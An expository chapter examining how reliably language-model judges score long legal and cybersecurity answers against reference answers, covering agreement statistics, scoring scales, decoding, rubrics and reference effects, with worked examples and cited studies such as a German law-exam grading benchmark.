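# How reliable language-model judges are when they score long legal and cybersecurity answers against reference answers

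## Scoring long answers with a language model

A judge model, or judge, is a language model that grades the output of other language models. It receives a question, another model's answer and, usually, a reference answer that an expert wrote or approved, and it returns a number or a verdict. Developers use these scores to compare models and to find out whether a round of training helped. Judges are most appealing when a qualified person would need considerable time to check an answer properly, as with four paragraphs about tenancy law or an intrusion into a company's network. How much the scores can be trusted depends a good deal on what they are used for.

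### Why simpler methods fall short

The cheapest method, exact match, accepts an answer only if it is identical to the reference. It suits multiple-choice questions but fails on almost every other kind. In *ExCyTIn-Bench* (2025), a test of AI agents on cyber threat investigation, the agents often ignored the required format, for example by writing a full sentence when the right answer was just an IP address. A string comparison would have marked such answers wrong, so the benchmark uses OpenAI's GPT-4o as a judge. The paper reports that a manual check of 163 verdicts found no errors, and a main reason it gives is that each agent submits a single string, which is easy to check, whereas a long legal answer contains no such string.

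Word-overlap metrics give credit for partial matches. BLEU measures how many of the new answer's short word sequences also occur in the reference, and ROUGE measures how much of the reference appears in the new answer. BERTScore, a later metric, compares words using a neural network's representation of their meaning in context, so a paraphrase still earns credit. But two sentences can overlap almost completely and give opposite legal advice. In an invented example, "The tenant may withhold rent until the landlord repairs the heating" and "The tenant may not withhold rent until the landlord repairs the heating" differ only by the word "not", yet a tenant who relied on the wrong one could be evicted.

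In practice, metrics such as BERTScore often barely differ between models of very different ability. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions and 737 free-text questions. Accuracy on the multiple-choice questions ranged from 0.577 to 0.905, but average BERTScores on the free-text questions all fell between 0.699 and 0.717. In cybersecurity, the survey *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026) reports that ROUGE, BLEU and BERTScore were rejected for CyberThreat-Eval, a benchmark that follows the workflow of threat-intelligence analysts, in favour of criteria that analysts judge.

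In German law, however, METEOR, another overlap metric, tracked the grades of blind human reviewers fairly well. Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues (2026) found a correlation of about 0.72 (1 would be perfect) on 45 exam solutions in their benchmark, *BenGER*. They think this is because German law students learn to write case solutions in a fixed four-step scheme with many statutory citations, so good answers tend to share a lot of text. Overlap metrics also sorted the 12 systems into roughly the same tiers as a language-model judge did, but ranked the middle systems differently. Nagl and colleagues take that difference as a reason to prefer the judge, although the comparison alone doesn't show which ranking of the middle systems was right.

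The remaining option is expert grading, which takes too long at this scale. The Colombian benchmark produced 737 × 15 = 11,055 free-text answers. At ten minutes each, which is probably optimistic, one lawyer would need about 1,840 hours to grade them all, or roughly a working year, and each new model would add more. Experts therefore grade a sample, and a judge grades the rest. Manrique and colleagues had a legal expert and two students check 323 of the judge's decisions. Nagl and colleagues collected 180 expert reviews, compared with 13,514 model answers.

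### The parts of the procedure

The candidate answer is the answer being scored, and the candidate model is the model that wrote it. The judge's prompt contains both the candidate answer and a reference answer, which is an example of a good answer. A rubric is the set of written criteria the judge should use for scoring, with or without points attached. Some rubrics are a few lines long. Nagl and colleagues give their judge a longer one, with ten dimensions that range from the correctness of the result to terminology and formalities and add up to 100 points.

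A judge can score each answer on its own (pointwise scoring) or pick the better of two answers to the same question (pairwise comparison). *Toward Cybersecurity-Expert Small Language Models* (2025) used pairwise comparison. Thirty experts wrote 115 open-ended questions, and OpenAI's o3 chose between two models' answers at a time, with access to expert-selected documents.

The method took its present form in 2023. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 compare chatbots' answers to open-ended questions, including the 80 in their MT-bench. GPT-4 agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other. Yang Liu and colleagues published G-Eval the same year, which had the judge reason step by step and fill in a form. In *Judge's Verdict*, Han, Titericz Junior and colleagues (2025)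 credit G-Eval with bringing scores for summaries and dialogue closer to human scores.

Zheng and colleagues noted drawbacks to both pairwise comparison and pointwise scoring. In pairwise comparison, the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of systems, so six systems make 15 pairs and thirty make 435. Pointwise scoring needs only one score per answer, but it can miss small differences between two answers, and its scores are likely to shift more than pairwise verdicts if the judge model changes. Anyone comparing many systems will still lean towards pointwise scoring.

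### A running case: six ways to fine-tune a model

One published study shows the whole procedure at work on both law and security. Vennemeyer, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Objective Matters*, compared six methods of fine-tuning, that is, of training an existing model further on a narrower set of data. They kept the data, the base model and the optimisation settings the same and varied only the training objective:

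- Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to reproduce good answers.
- Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains it on pairs of a preferred and a rejected answer.
- Odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO) adds a contrast of that kind to supervised training.
- KL-regularised fine-tuning penalises the model for moving away from its original behaviour.
- Conditional fine-tuning puts a control marker, such as one for "safe", in front of the prompt.
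- Inoculation prompting makes about half of the training prompts ask openly for some bad behaviour, in the hope that the model won't then show it unasked.

The training budgets grew from 25,000 tokens (word fragments) to as many as 800,000. The fine-tuning study is mainly about safety, specifically how easily a user can talk each fine-tuned model into a harmful answer. It plots this vulnerability against capability, which it measures by accuracy in school mathematics and by a judge's average score in law and security.

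The legal questions come from a long-form question-answering dataset that Utkarsh Ujwal and colleagues published in 2024. The security questions come from a 2024 threat-intelligence dataset by a user named Swaption2009, which the study's bibliography lists as a "private or custom dataset". The judge is Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct-2507, a mid-sized open-weight model from Alibaba. Its prompt contains the question, the reference answer, the candidate answer and a short rubric about correctness, reasoning and completeness. The prompt does not identify the candidate model, its training method or its training budget. The judge returns a single integer from 1 to 100. Vennemeyer and colleagues average the scores over the questions and report each mean with a 95% confidence interval.

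Vennemeyer and colleagues score every system in the comparison with the same judge model, prompt and settings. They grant that scoring by a language model is imperfect, but defend their scores on the grounds that they care about relative trends and that any systematic bias in the shared judge "is expected to affect all methods similarly". That hope is reasonable, but they report no expert scores on either dataset to support it. A proper test of it comes later, after the evidence on how judges go wrong.

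### Repeating, agreeing and ordering

People who call a judge reliable may mean that it gives the same answer the same score twice, that it agrees with experts, or that it ranks systems in the right order. Meeting one of these standards is only weak evidence that a judge meets the others.

A judge that gave every answer a score of 70 would be perfectly consistent but useless. A judge can also be unreliable on single answers and still rank systems well, because the errors average out over hundreds of questions. Manrique and colleagues scored the same answers with two different automatic methods. The rank correlation between the two sets of scores was a moderate 0.56 for individual answers and 0.97 for the averages of the 15 models.

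A scorer can also rank systems correctly even when it agrees less well with people on single answers. In *Judging the Judges*, Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues (2024) compared thirteen judge models and two string-matching methods with human graders on 400 trivia questions, which nine systems had answered. One of the string methods accepts any answer that contains the reference string. Its verdicts on single answers matched the human ones much less well than GPT-4 Turbo's did, but its ranking of the nine systems was almost identical to the human ranking. They compare this kind of scorer to a very strict teacher who gives everyone low marks but still knows who is best in the class. The nine systems ranged from small Llama 2 models to GPT-4 Turbo, though, which makes them easier to rank than six fine-tuned versions of one base model would be.

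### Measuring agreement

Percent agreement is the share of answers to which judge and expert give the same grade. It flatters the judge whenever one grade dominates. Suppose an expert rejects 90 answers out of 100. A judge that rejects all 100 agrees with the expert 90% of the time, and it would have done so without reading a word. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Pₒ is the observed agreement, and Pₑ is the agreement expected if both graders assigned their usual mix of grades at random. In the example both are 0.90, so kappa is 0. In practice, Thakur and colleagues, using a close relative of kappa, found judges with more than 90% agreement whose overall scores for a system differed from the human score by more than 10 points.

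Plain kappa penalizes every mismatch equally, so on a 100-point scale, 71 against 72 counts as much as 10 against 95. Quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) penalizes each disagreement by the square of its size, so a two-point gap counts four times as much as a one-point gap. QWK is 1 minus the ratio of the observed penalty to the penalty expected by chance. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

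Pearson correlation measures how closely the judge's scores follow a rising straight line when plotted against the expert's. Spearman correlation is the same calculation on ranks instead of scores, so only the order counts. Neither changes if the judge adds the same number of points to every answer's score.

Five invented answers make the difference visible:

| Answer | Expert's score | Judge's score | Expert's rank | Judge's rank |
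|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 95 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 70 | 85 | 2 | 2 |
| C | 55 | 70 | 3 | 3 |
| D | 50 | 65 | 4 | 4 |
| E | 35 | 50 | 5 | 5 |

For these five pairs of scores, Pearson and Spearman correlation are both exactly 1. Percent agreement is 0 because no scores match, and plain kappa is slightly below zero, at −0.09. QWK is 0.69, which many readers would take for decent agreement. How reliable the judge appears therefore depends on the statistic chosen. Its error is in severity, meaning how low or high it scores overall. It scores every answer 15 points too high. This doesn't change which of two answers scores higher, or by how much, but if the pass mark is 60, the expert passes two answers and the judge passes four.

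A similar problem arose in the Colombian benchmark, except that the judge was too harsh. It scored answers from 1 to 5, and the human graders worked blind. Manrique and colleagues report a Spearman correlation of 0.88 between the judge's ranking of the models and the human ranking, and a QWK of 0.635 on the individual scores. On average the judge scored about half a point too low, enough that only 8.8% of answers counted as useful to a practising lawyer by its scores, compared with 41.8% by the human scores. A law firm could have used the ranking to choose between models, but the judge's scores would have badly misled a firm deciding whether to use any model at all.

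Han and colleagues tested 54 judge models, including Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct-2507, the judge in the fine-tuning study, on 1,994 answers that had each been graded by three people. Its scores had a Pearson correlation of 0.846 with the average human score. Its kappa with the individual graders averaged 0.780, just below the 0.801 among the graders themselves. This agreement is strong, but the questions came from general reading-comprehension sets, technical support and company documents, and the scale had only three levels (wrong, partly right and right). The results are therefore little evidence of whether the same model can distinguish a 62 from a 70 on a page of legal reasoning.

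## How the judge turns an answer into a number

Every legal and security score in the fine-tuning study began as one short reply from the judge model. Vennemeyer and colleagues print both judge prompts in full, so readers can follow a scoring call almost from start to finish.

### One scoring call

A script fills three slots in a prompt template with the question, the reference answer and the candidate answer. The legal template first describes the judge as an expert legal evaluator, then gives the scale, the criteria and the three texts. It ends with the instruction "Reply with ONLY a single integer from 1 to 100".

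The judge processes this text as tokens and computes a probability for every token that could come next. After an instruction like that one, most of the probability usually falls on digits. Qwen models, including the judge in this study, split numbers into single digits, so a score of 80 takes three steps: an 8, a 0 and a marker that ends the reply. The probability of the whole score is the product of the three:

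p(80) = p(8) × p(0 after 8) × p(end after 80)

Some other model families store numbers of up to three digits as one token, and then a single step settles the score.

The decoding settings determine which token the software picks. At a temperature of 0 it always takes the most likely one, which is called greedy decoding. At higher temperatures it draws a token at random, in proportion to the probabilities or to a flattened or sharpened version of them. When each digit is a separate token, greedy decoding can miss the most likely score. Suppose 85 has a probability of 0.40, and 72, 75 and 78 have 0.20 each. A first digit of 7 has a total probability of 0.60, so greedy decoding picks it and produces a score in the seventies, although 85 was twice as likely as any score there. Vennemeyer and colleagues kept the decoding settings the same for all runs but do not report them, so a reader can't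 tell whether their scores are greedy choices or random draws.

Last, a parser extracts the integer from the judge's reply. This is easy if the reply is "80". If it is "80/100", a parser that takes the last number will record 100. If it is "On a scale of 1 to 100, I would give this 72", a parser that takes the first number will record 1. The judge may also refuse to give a score, which seems most likely in security, where a good answer can contain working attack code.

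Judges sometimes fail to return a usable score. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) ran five judges on the same 500 prompts, and two of them left some answers unscored. In the worst case, 486 prompts had all their answers scored. *AutoSec-RAN* (Mishra, Moore and colleagues, 2026), which describes a model that answers security questions about mobile networks, gives a rule for such failures. The parser rejects any malformed reply, the software retries up to three times at low temperature, and an item that still fails is left out of the average.

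The rule for handling failed replies from the judge can change the result. Suppose ten of 200 answers have no valid score and the other 190 average 70. Dropping the ten gives a mean of 70, while counting each as a 1 gives 66.6. That gap could be mistaken for a difference between two fine-tuning methods. Dropping them is usually better, but it is only safe if the failures are unrelated to the answers. If one fine-tuned model writes more attack code than another and the judge refuses to score exactly those answers, the two averages no longer cover the same questions. Vennemeyer and colleagues do not report a rule for failed replies or how many there were.

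### What the two prompts leave open

The legal prompt lists four criteria: legal correctness and doctrinal accuracy, quality of reasoning, use of relevant precedent or principles, and clarity and completeness. The security prompt lists three: technical correctness, completeness, and practical usefulness as cybersecurity advice. It has no separate criterion for reasoning or clarity, so a score of 70 measures different things in law and security.

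Neither prompt gives the criteria any weights, so two judges could follow the same prompt and score the same answer very differently. For example, a legal answer might reach the wrong conclusion but be clearly argued, cite suitable precedents and cover every issue. A judge that weighted the four criteria equally might give it 75, while one that treated correctness as decisive might give it 10, as many lawyers would.

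The prompts also describe only the two ends of the scale, with 1 as "very poor" and 100 as "excellent". The meaning of a 40 or a 70 depends on the judge model's training. A rubric with points attached to each item would define more of the scale.

Both prompts include a sensible warning that the reference answer is not a required format, so an answer with a different structure can still earn full marks. But neither prompt specifies whether a correct point that is missing from the reference should earn credit. The warning in the legal prompt also refers to a "GOLD RESPONSE" although the slot is labeled "REFERENCE ANSWER", a small slip that is probably harmless.

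Under both prompts, the judge must return only the integer. The judge is the instruct version of its model, which doesn't generate hidden reasoning before it answers. After reading four paragraphs of legal text, it therefore starts its output with the first digit of the score.

### What happens on a scale of 1 to 100

Judges that score on a 100-point scale use far fewer than 100 different scores. Landesberg had GPT-5, at a temperature of 0, score answers to 5,000 chatbot prompts from 0 to 100, and it used only about 20 different values. As a result, 66.5% of comparisons between similar answers ended in a tie, compared with 16.1% under the reference scores.

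When Landesberg showed GPT-5 pairs of answers side by side in a follow-up, though, it could often tell those answers apart. On the 3,662 pairs that had tied even though the reference scores favoured one answer, GPT-5 now chose a winner 97.9% of the time, with an accuracy of 78.5%. Much of the information had therefore been lost when GPT-5 turned its comparison into a number.

*A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) reports an extreme case from law, in which language models graded Thai bar exam essays on a scale with half-point steps. Where several graders marked the same essays, all 15 of Claude Haiku 4.5's scores were either 3.5 or 7.5. Its mean over the full set of 150 was 5.03, but almost none of its scores were close to that. Its written justifications were coherent legal analyses of the right length, so a reader who checked only those would have noticed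 nothing wrong.

Scores also cluster at the top of the scale. In *Same Judgment, Different Scores*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5-mini grade its own answers from 0 to 5, and 78.9% of the scores were the maximum. They also tried deliberately awkward ranges. On a scale of 6.2 to 7.2, the judge tended to give 7.0 where one would expect the top mark of 7.2. A 7.0 on that scale converts to only 80 out of 100. On average, 81.5% of answers moved by more than 10 points from their score on the 0–5 scale. The result suggests that a judge can favour a round number over the stated maximum, although nobody would use such a range in practice.

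Bunching is probably less of a problem for the fine-tuning study than it sounds, because the study's results are averages over many questions. If a better training method slightly improves every answer, some scores will rise from 80 to 85 while the rest stay the same, and the average will rise by roughly the right amount. On a single answer, though, the scores aren't precise enough for the difference between 78 and 82 to be meaningful. A ceiling is worse than bunching because averaging doesn't correct it. When two systems both get top marks on a question, their scores on it can't be used to tell which system is better.

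### Short scales and long scales

Kim and colleagues compared thirteen scoring ranges while keeping the answers, the judge and the criteria fixed. Relative to the 0–5 scale, 14.2% of the converted scores moved by more than 10 points out of 100, and 5.7% by more than 20. The unusual ranges account for a good part of this. Switching from 0–5 to 0–100 had a smaller effect on five of six benchmarks, where between 5.0% and 9.2% of scores moved by more than 10 points. On IFEval, which tests whether models follow explicit instructions, 24.2% did. Average scores shifted by at most 1.3 points, except on the open-ended prompts of Arena-Hard, where they fell from 97.4 to 93.3.

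In a wider comparison with eight benchmarks, scores moved by more than 10 points 19.9% of the time on tasks that call for judgment, compared with 11.8% on tasks with checkable answers. Long legal answers probably belong with the judgment tasks, even when the judge has a reference answer.

Kim and colleagues tested whether scores change, but not which scale gives scores closest to human opinion. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, had twelve graduate students and six judge models rate the same 150 items on three scales. They measured agreement between the average human and average judge scores with the intraclass correlation, which is 1 for perfect agreement. Like QWK, it drops if the judge is consistently too harsh or too lenient.

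| Scale | Intraclass correlation | Average gap, as a share of the scale |
|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | 0.853 | 11.1% |
| 0–10 | 0.805 | 12.2% |
| 0–100 | 0.840 | 11.5% |

Li and colleagues conclude that 0–5 is the best scale overall, but the evidence for preferring it to 0–100 is thin. When they reran one judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, at four temperatures, its agreement on the 0–100 scale ranged from 0.704 to 0.784, while the two scales differ by only 0.013 in the table. The ranking of the scales also changes with the task. The 0–10 scale came last overall but first on MT-bench, and 0–100 was best for judging how similar two sentences are. Raters could also use fractions on every scale, so 0–5 had many more than six levels. The experiment therefore tests the range of the numbers and provides little evidence about how many steps a scale should have.

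In *JudgeMoE*, Liu, James and colleagues (2026) also found that no scale was best in every case. They tested small judge models on scales of 1–3, 1–5, 1–7, 1–10 and 1–100, and each scale came first in at least one of 30 combinations of dataset and model. They then chose the scoring setup separately for each of 24 combinations, using one set of human-graded answers to choose it and another to test it. The chosen setups had an average rank correlation with human scores of 0.187, compared with 0.149 for a fixed 1–5 scale and 0.181 for a fixed 1–10 scale. All three correlations are low, and the gain over the 1–10 scale is tiny.

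The fine-tuning study's 1-to-100 scale is not a flaw in itself, but comparing its scores with those from a study that used a different scale is riskier.

### Using all the probabilities

The single integer throws away most of what the judge computed. An alternative is to weight every possible score by its probability:

weighted score = Σₖ k × p(k), for k from 1 to 100

Here p(k) is the probability of the score k, rescaled so that the probabilities of all valid scores add up to 1. Two invented answers show the effect:

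| | p(70) | p(75) | p(80) | p(85) | p(90) | Most likely score | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 80 | 78.5 |
| Answer B | 0 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 80 | 82.75 |

For answer A the sum is 7 + 22.5 + 36 + 8.5 + 4.5 = 78.5. Greedy decoding gives both answers an 80, although the rest of the judge's probability falls mostly below 80 for A and mostly above it for B. *TrustJudge* (2025) makes the same argument more generally, showing that very different distributions can share a most likely score and that the weighted score can separate them.

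The weighted score also loses information. A judge split evenly between 20 and 90 produces a 55, and so does a judge that puts all its probability on 55, but only the first case is a clear reason to have a lawyer review the answer.

Tests so far mostly favour weighting. In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) checked how often four judge models picked the answer people preferred. Weighting did better than taking the most likely verdict in 92 of 120 comparisons. When GPT-4o scored answers one at a time from 1 to 9 without writing its reasoning, weighting raised its accuracy on RewardBench, a collection of preferred and rejected answers, from 84.0% to 88.0%. The accuracy of the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B rose from 72.2% to 79.3%. Liu and colleagues also found that weighted scores tracked human scores better in most of their usable runs.

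The gain comes largely from breaking ties, which a longer scale does not reliably do. When Wang and colleagues replaced the 9-point scale with a 99-point one, GPT-4o's most likely scores tied on 20% of pairs, up from 17%, and its accuracy fell from 84.0% to 81.7%. Llama-3.1-8B had fewer ties on the longer scale but still tied on 24% of pairs.

None of these experiments tested long answers in law or security; they used general chat, summaries and similar material. Token probabilities can also be misleading. When Landesberg compared ways of measuring GPT-5's confidence in its pairwise verdicts, token probabilities had an average calibration error of 0.27, against 0.12 when the prompt simply asked for an estimate. Some commercial providers don't reveal token probabilities. Weighting should also help less when comparing whole systems than when choosing between two answers, because averaging over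 many questions already smooths out bunching.

Still, using the probabilities would have taken little extra computation in the fine-tuning study. The judge is an open-weight model, so anyone running it can read them. Because the judge generates the digits of a score separately, this adds a few steps per answer.

### Reasoning before the score

It seems clear that a judge should compare an answer with the reference answer in writing before scoring it. Each token a model generates depends on all the text before it, so the score can draw on the written comparison. A human reader can also check the comparison. Zheng and colleagues reported early evidence for this approach in 2023.

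Wang and colleagues found that asking the judge to reason before scoring often makes the results worse. When their judges scored answers and the researchers used the weighted score, leaving out the reasoning gave better results in 30 of 40 comparisons. Their explanation is that once the judge has written one line of argument, its score follows from that argument and no longer reflects its earlier uncertainty. Consistent with this, the standard deviation of GPT-4o's probability distribution over scores on RewardBench averaged 10.3% of the scale without reasoning and 3.9% with it.

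How much the judge's reasoning matters depends on how one reads off the score. When judges scored RewardBench answers one at a time, dropping the reasoning raised accuracy by an average of 6.5 percentage points with the weighted score, but only 1.4 points with the most likely score. For GPT-4o with the most likely score, reasoning helped slightly (85.1% with it, 84.0% without). On these figures, asking for a bare integer probably did the fine-tuning study little harm.

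But the experiment differs from grading a legal answer. Wang and colleagues asked for a brief explanation, tried one prompt per setting, and did not test longer reasoning. Reasoning was also essential in one of their settings, where the judges had to name the better of two answers without scoring them. There, Prometheus-2-7B, a small model trained for grading, fell from 75.4% to 33.4% on MT-bench when it had to answer straight away. Wang and colleagues suggest that small models find it harder to compare two answers in one prompt, so the benefit of reasoning outweighs the lost information. Checking four paragraphs against a reference may well be hard in the same way. We don't know whether reasoning would help there, but testing a given judge on a modest human-graded sample could settle the question for that judge.

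Mishra and colleagues have their judge give its scores first and a short rationale afterwards, so that the rationale can't influence the scores. The drawback is that the rationale may explain a score well but comes too late to correct it.

### Several scores instead of one

The AutoSec-RAN judge returns four numbers between 0 and 1. Faithfulness is about avoiding unsupported claims, correctness about technical agreement with the reference answer, and actionability about whether a security analyst could use the answer directly. Coverage is about whether the answer contains a list of required points. Mishra and colleagues combine the first three:

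overall = 0.3 × faithfulness + 0.5 × correctness + 0.2 × actionability

They report coverage separately because the lists of required points differ too much between questions.

Unlike a single score, separate scores let readers see the weights and disagree with them. An answer with 0.9 for faithfulness, 0.5 for correctness and 0.9 for actionability gets 0.70 overall, which is the pass mark. Someone running a mobile network might find that too generous for an answer that is only half correct. A 70 from the fine-tuning study may reflect the same trade-off, but readers can't tell. Separate scores don't solve the problems of scale, because a language model still produces the numbers between 0 and 1. Kim and colleagues found that judges' scores on a 0–1 scale differ from their scores on a 0–5 scale about as much as scores on many other ranges do.

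By contrast, Han and colleagues use only three levels and describe each one. Their judge gives 0 for no alignment with the reference answer, 2 for partial alignment and 4 for exact alignment. It rates each answer twice, with prompts that present the question, the answer and the reference in different orders. The final score is the average of the two ratings divided by 4, so ratings of 4 and 2 give 0.75. The only possible scores are 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1.

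Changing the order guards against a judge that favours whatever comes first or last. Mishra and colleagues keep the order fixed for the same purpose, but that exposes every answer to the same effect without removing it. The judge also relies less on its training when the levels are described than when it is given only a scale of 1 to 100. The described levels suit short factual answers, which are usually right, wrong or partly right. On a page of legal advice, "partial" would cover almost everything from an answer with one correct sentence to an answer missing one exception.

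## What the reference answer and the marking scheme contribute

The judge in the fine-tuning study gets a reference answer and a few lines of criteria, but no guidance on how many points to deduct for a missing exception. The most direct test of how much such information matters is *GradeLegal* (Al Zubaer, Wendlinger and colleagues, 2026), in which language models graded the same German law school exam answers under several prompts, some with much more information than others.

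### The same exam with more and less help

The material was 87 student scripts from two exams. Sixteen were on a public-law case in which a resident sues a city over its ban on feeding pigeons, and 71 were on a criminal-law case involving a doctored inspection sticker, a car crash, a false alibi and a legally doubtful search. Experts had already graded every script on the German scale from 0 to 18, where 4 is the pass mark.

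Twenty-seven models then graded each script three times with each of four prompts. The barest prompt gave little more than the scale. The other three added grading instructions along with a rubric that assigns points, a sample solution by the course instructor, or both. The best model, GPT-5, reached these QWK values:

| Information in the prompt | Public law | Criminal law |
|---|---|---|
| Little more than the scale | 0.576 | 0.309 |
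| Instructions and sample solution | 0.793 | 0.392 |
| Instructions and rubric | 0.846 | 0.557 |
| Instructions, rubric and sample solution | 0.911 | 0.599 |

When the prompt included everything, GPT-5 agreed with the public-law instructor as closely as human assistants did when they graded with his rubric (both 0.911).

The rubric helped GPT-5 more than the sample solution did, which is a little surprising because a rubric usually contains less law than the solution behind it. Al Zubaer and colleagues found the same tendency on average across the models. Their explanation is that a rubric with points shows how much an answer should lose for skipping one issue out of five. With only a sample solution, which shows what a perfect answer contains, the grader has to work out that deduction itself.

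The tendency is weaker than the paper's summary suggests, though. In its results, the rubric led to higher agreement than the sample solution for only 15 of the 27 models in public law and 16 in criminal law. Providing both gave the highest agreement for 17 models in public law. GPT-5.1's agreement even fell with more information, from 0.596 with the barest prompt to 0.361 with the fullest, for no obvious reason. The evidence is stronger that the barest prompt is a poor choice, since most models' agreement was close to zero with it.

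Al Zubaer and colleagues cite a similar result from American law schools. In a study by Kevin Cope and colleagues, GPT-5 graded 205 answers from four final exams. Its scores correlated with the professors' grades at up to 0.93 with a detailed rubric and up to 0.80 without explicit guidance.

### Why criminal law came out worse

GPT-5 was far worse at grading criminal law than public law, and so was nearly every other capable model. The two exams differ in almost everything besides subject, so the gap doesn't show that criminal law is harder to grade. The public-law students had five hours and only their statute books, while the criminal-law students had months and could use any source. The criminal-law scripts average 11,800 tokens, compared with 2,700 for public law, and the case raises more issues. Al Zubaer and colleagues think this explains part of the gap.

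The human grades may explain some of the rest. In public law, the instructor who set the exam graded it with his own rubric, and the models got the same rubric. In criminal law, research assistants graded from a sample solution, while the models used a rubric that a legal expert wrote for the new study and the graders had never used. The paper also does not report how well human graders agree on the criminal-law scripts. If two graders would reach only 0.7, then 0.599 is quite good.

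Each field also contributes only one case, so another criminal-law problem might have given a very different result. The sample of 16 scripts is very small too. Random grades in public law had an average QWK of 0.068 with a standard deviation of 0.365, so a useless grader could reach 0.4 by chance. GPT-5's standard deviation was only 0.016, but that measures how much its agreement varied over three runs on the same 16 scripts, not how much it would vary with different students.

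### The fine-tuning study's judge on the same exam

The list of 27 models includes Qwen3-30B-it, which is very probably Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct-2507, the judge from the fine-tuning study. This is likely because the list has separate instruct and thinking versions of the 30B model, and Alibaba first offered them separately in July 2025, the date that "2507" stands for.

With the rubric and the sample solution, this model reached a QWK of 0.104 in public law and 0.082 in criminal law. With the sample solution but no rubric, which is closer to the fine-tuning study's prompt, it reached 0.092 and 0.036, which is hard to distinguish from random grading. The fine-tuning study's judge had come close to human agreement on the short answers in Han and colleagues' test.

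The fine-tuning study's answers are much shorter than a law exam script and aren't in German, so the judge may well do better on them. Part of the low agreement may also come from a difference in severity, which would matter less in a comparison. Even so, of all the figures in this chapter, these give the strongest reason to doubt what any single legal score in the study means.

What the judge seems to lack is reasoning. The thinking versions of three Qwen models, which write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, did far better with the full prompt than the versions without it:

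| Model | Public law, without reasoning | Public law, with reasoning | Criminal law, without reasoning | Criminal law, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 0.104 | 0.506 | 0.082 | 0.306 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 0.263 | 0.789 | 0.052 | 0.336 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.366 | 0.787 | 0.096 | 0.453 |

The two versions of each model also differ in their training, so the comparison doesn't isolate reasoning. A small Mistral model, Ministral 3, did worse with reasoning (0.287 in public law, versus 0.514 without it). But the gaps are large and come from legal grading, so for long legal answers they deserve more weight than Wang and colleagues' chat experiments, where reasoning often hurt performance.

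### Pooling several judges

Al Zubaer and colleagues also combined the grades of three open-weight models at a time. With the full prompt, the median grade of three large models reached a QWK of 0.881 in public law, compared with 0.790 for the best of the three alone. The gain in criminal law was much smaller (0.467 against 0.453). For three smaller models, taking the lowest grade worked best, with a QWK of 0.829 against 0.789 in public law and 0.488 against 0.336 in criminal law.

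Taking the median grade helps when models err in different directions, because it limits the effect of a single extreme grade. Taking the lowest grade probably helps because it makes the result stricter, and several models graded criminal law scripts too generously. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, gave 39% of those scripts at least two points too many. Subtracting a point or two from every grade might have worked about as well.

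Pooling judges' scores can also fail. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), the median of three language-model judges never beat the most accurate single judge and trailed it by up to 12.8 percentage points, because the judges shared too many mistakes. When another, cheaper kind of judge was confidently wrong, the median matched its wrong answer in 73 of 84 cases. The data did not include legal exams, but nothing about law makes shared mistakes less likely.

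### Scoring without a reference

A judge with no reference answer relies on what it learned in training, and it tends to be too lenient. In *LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer*, Chalamalasetti and Vajjala (2026) tested judges in three languages with and without a reference. Without one, the judges often accepted wrong answers. Adding a reference reversed up to 85% of the verdicts in some settings, and on a subset with human annotations, the changes mostly brought the judges' verdicts closer to those of the annotators.

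Scores on a scale are also less reliable when the judge has no reference answer. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) examined 12 judge models on 5,000 prompts and found that ratings without a reference clustered near the top of the scale and changed from run to run. Most answers look good to a judge that has nothing to compare them with, and so would a fluent but wrong paragraph on limitation periods if the judge didn't know the correct period.

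### How a reference misleads

A reference answer in law usually contains one of several defensible arguments. Suppose the reference answer is that a tenant with broken heating may reduce the rent, and the candidate answer is that the tenant may end the lease, which is also correct. A judge that looks for the rent reduction will mark the candidate answer down.

*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) tested judges on news summaries, where many different texts are acceptable. The judges had to find errors that human annotators had marked. When they were shown the original article, a larger share of the errors they reported were real. Adding a correct reference summary alongside the article removed 82% of that gain. On questions with a single right answer, a reference helped. Long legal answers fall between these two cases, since the conclusion may be fixed while different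 lines of reasoning can lead to it. One alternative is to give the judge source documents, as *Toward Cybersecurity-Expert Small Language Models* did.

A reference can also be too short. Chae, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Case Law*, collected 876 questions about South Korean fire-safety rules, with official answers from the National Fire Agency. GPT-4o judged whether a model's answer was correct and sufficiently complete relative to the official one. For a sample of answers that GPT-4o itself had written, two of the researchers made the same decision:

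| | Humans accept | Humans reject |
|---|---|---|
| Judge accepts | 61.2% | 0.9% |
| Judge rejects | 10.8% | 27.1% |

The judge and the humans agreed on 88.3% of the answers (a kappa of about 0.74). In nearly all the disagreements, the judge rejected an answer that the humans accepted. It rejected 15% of the answers they accepted (10.8 of 72.0 percentage points) and accepted only about 3% of those they rejected. The judge therefore marked 62.1% of GPT-4o's answers correct, compared with 72.0% for the humans.

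When Chae and colleagues read through the disagreements, they found that the judge wrongly rejected answers mostly where the official answer was brief. It treated the official answer as complete and penalised extra detail. The two human raters were not lawyers, although they had the official answers and the relevant rules. If Chae and colleagues are right, the error would affect comparisons between models, because a model that writes more specific answers would lose more points than one that keeps to the basics.

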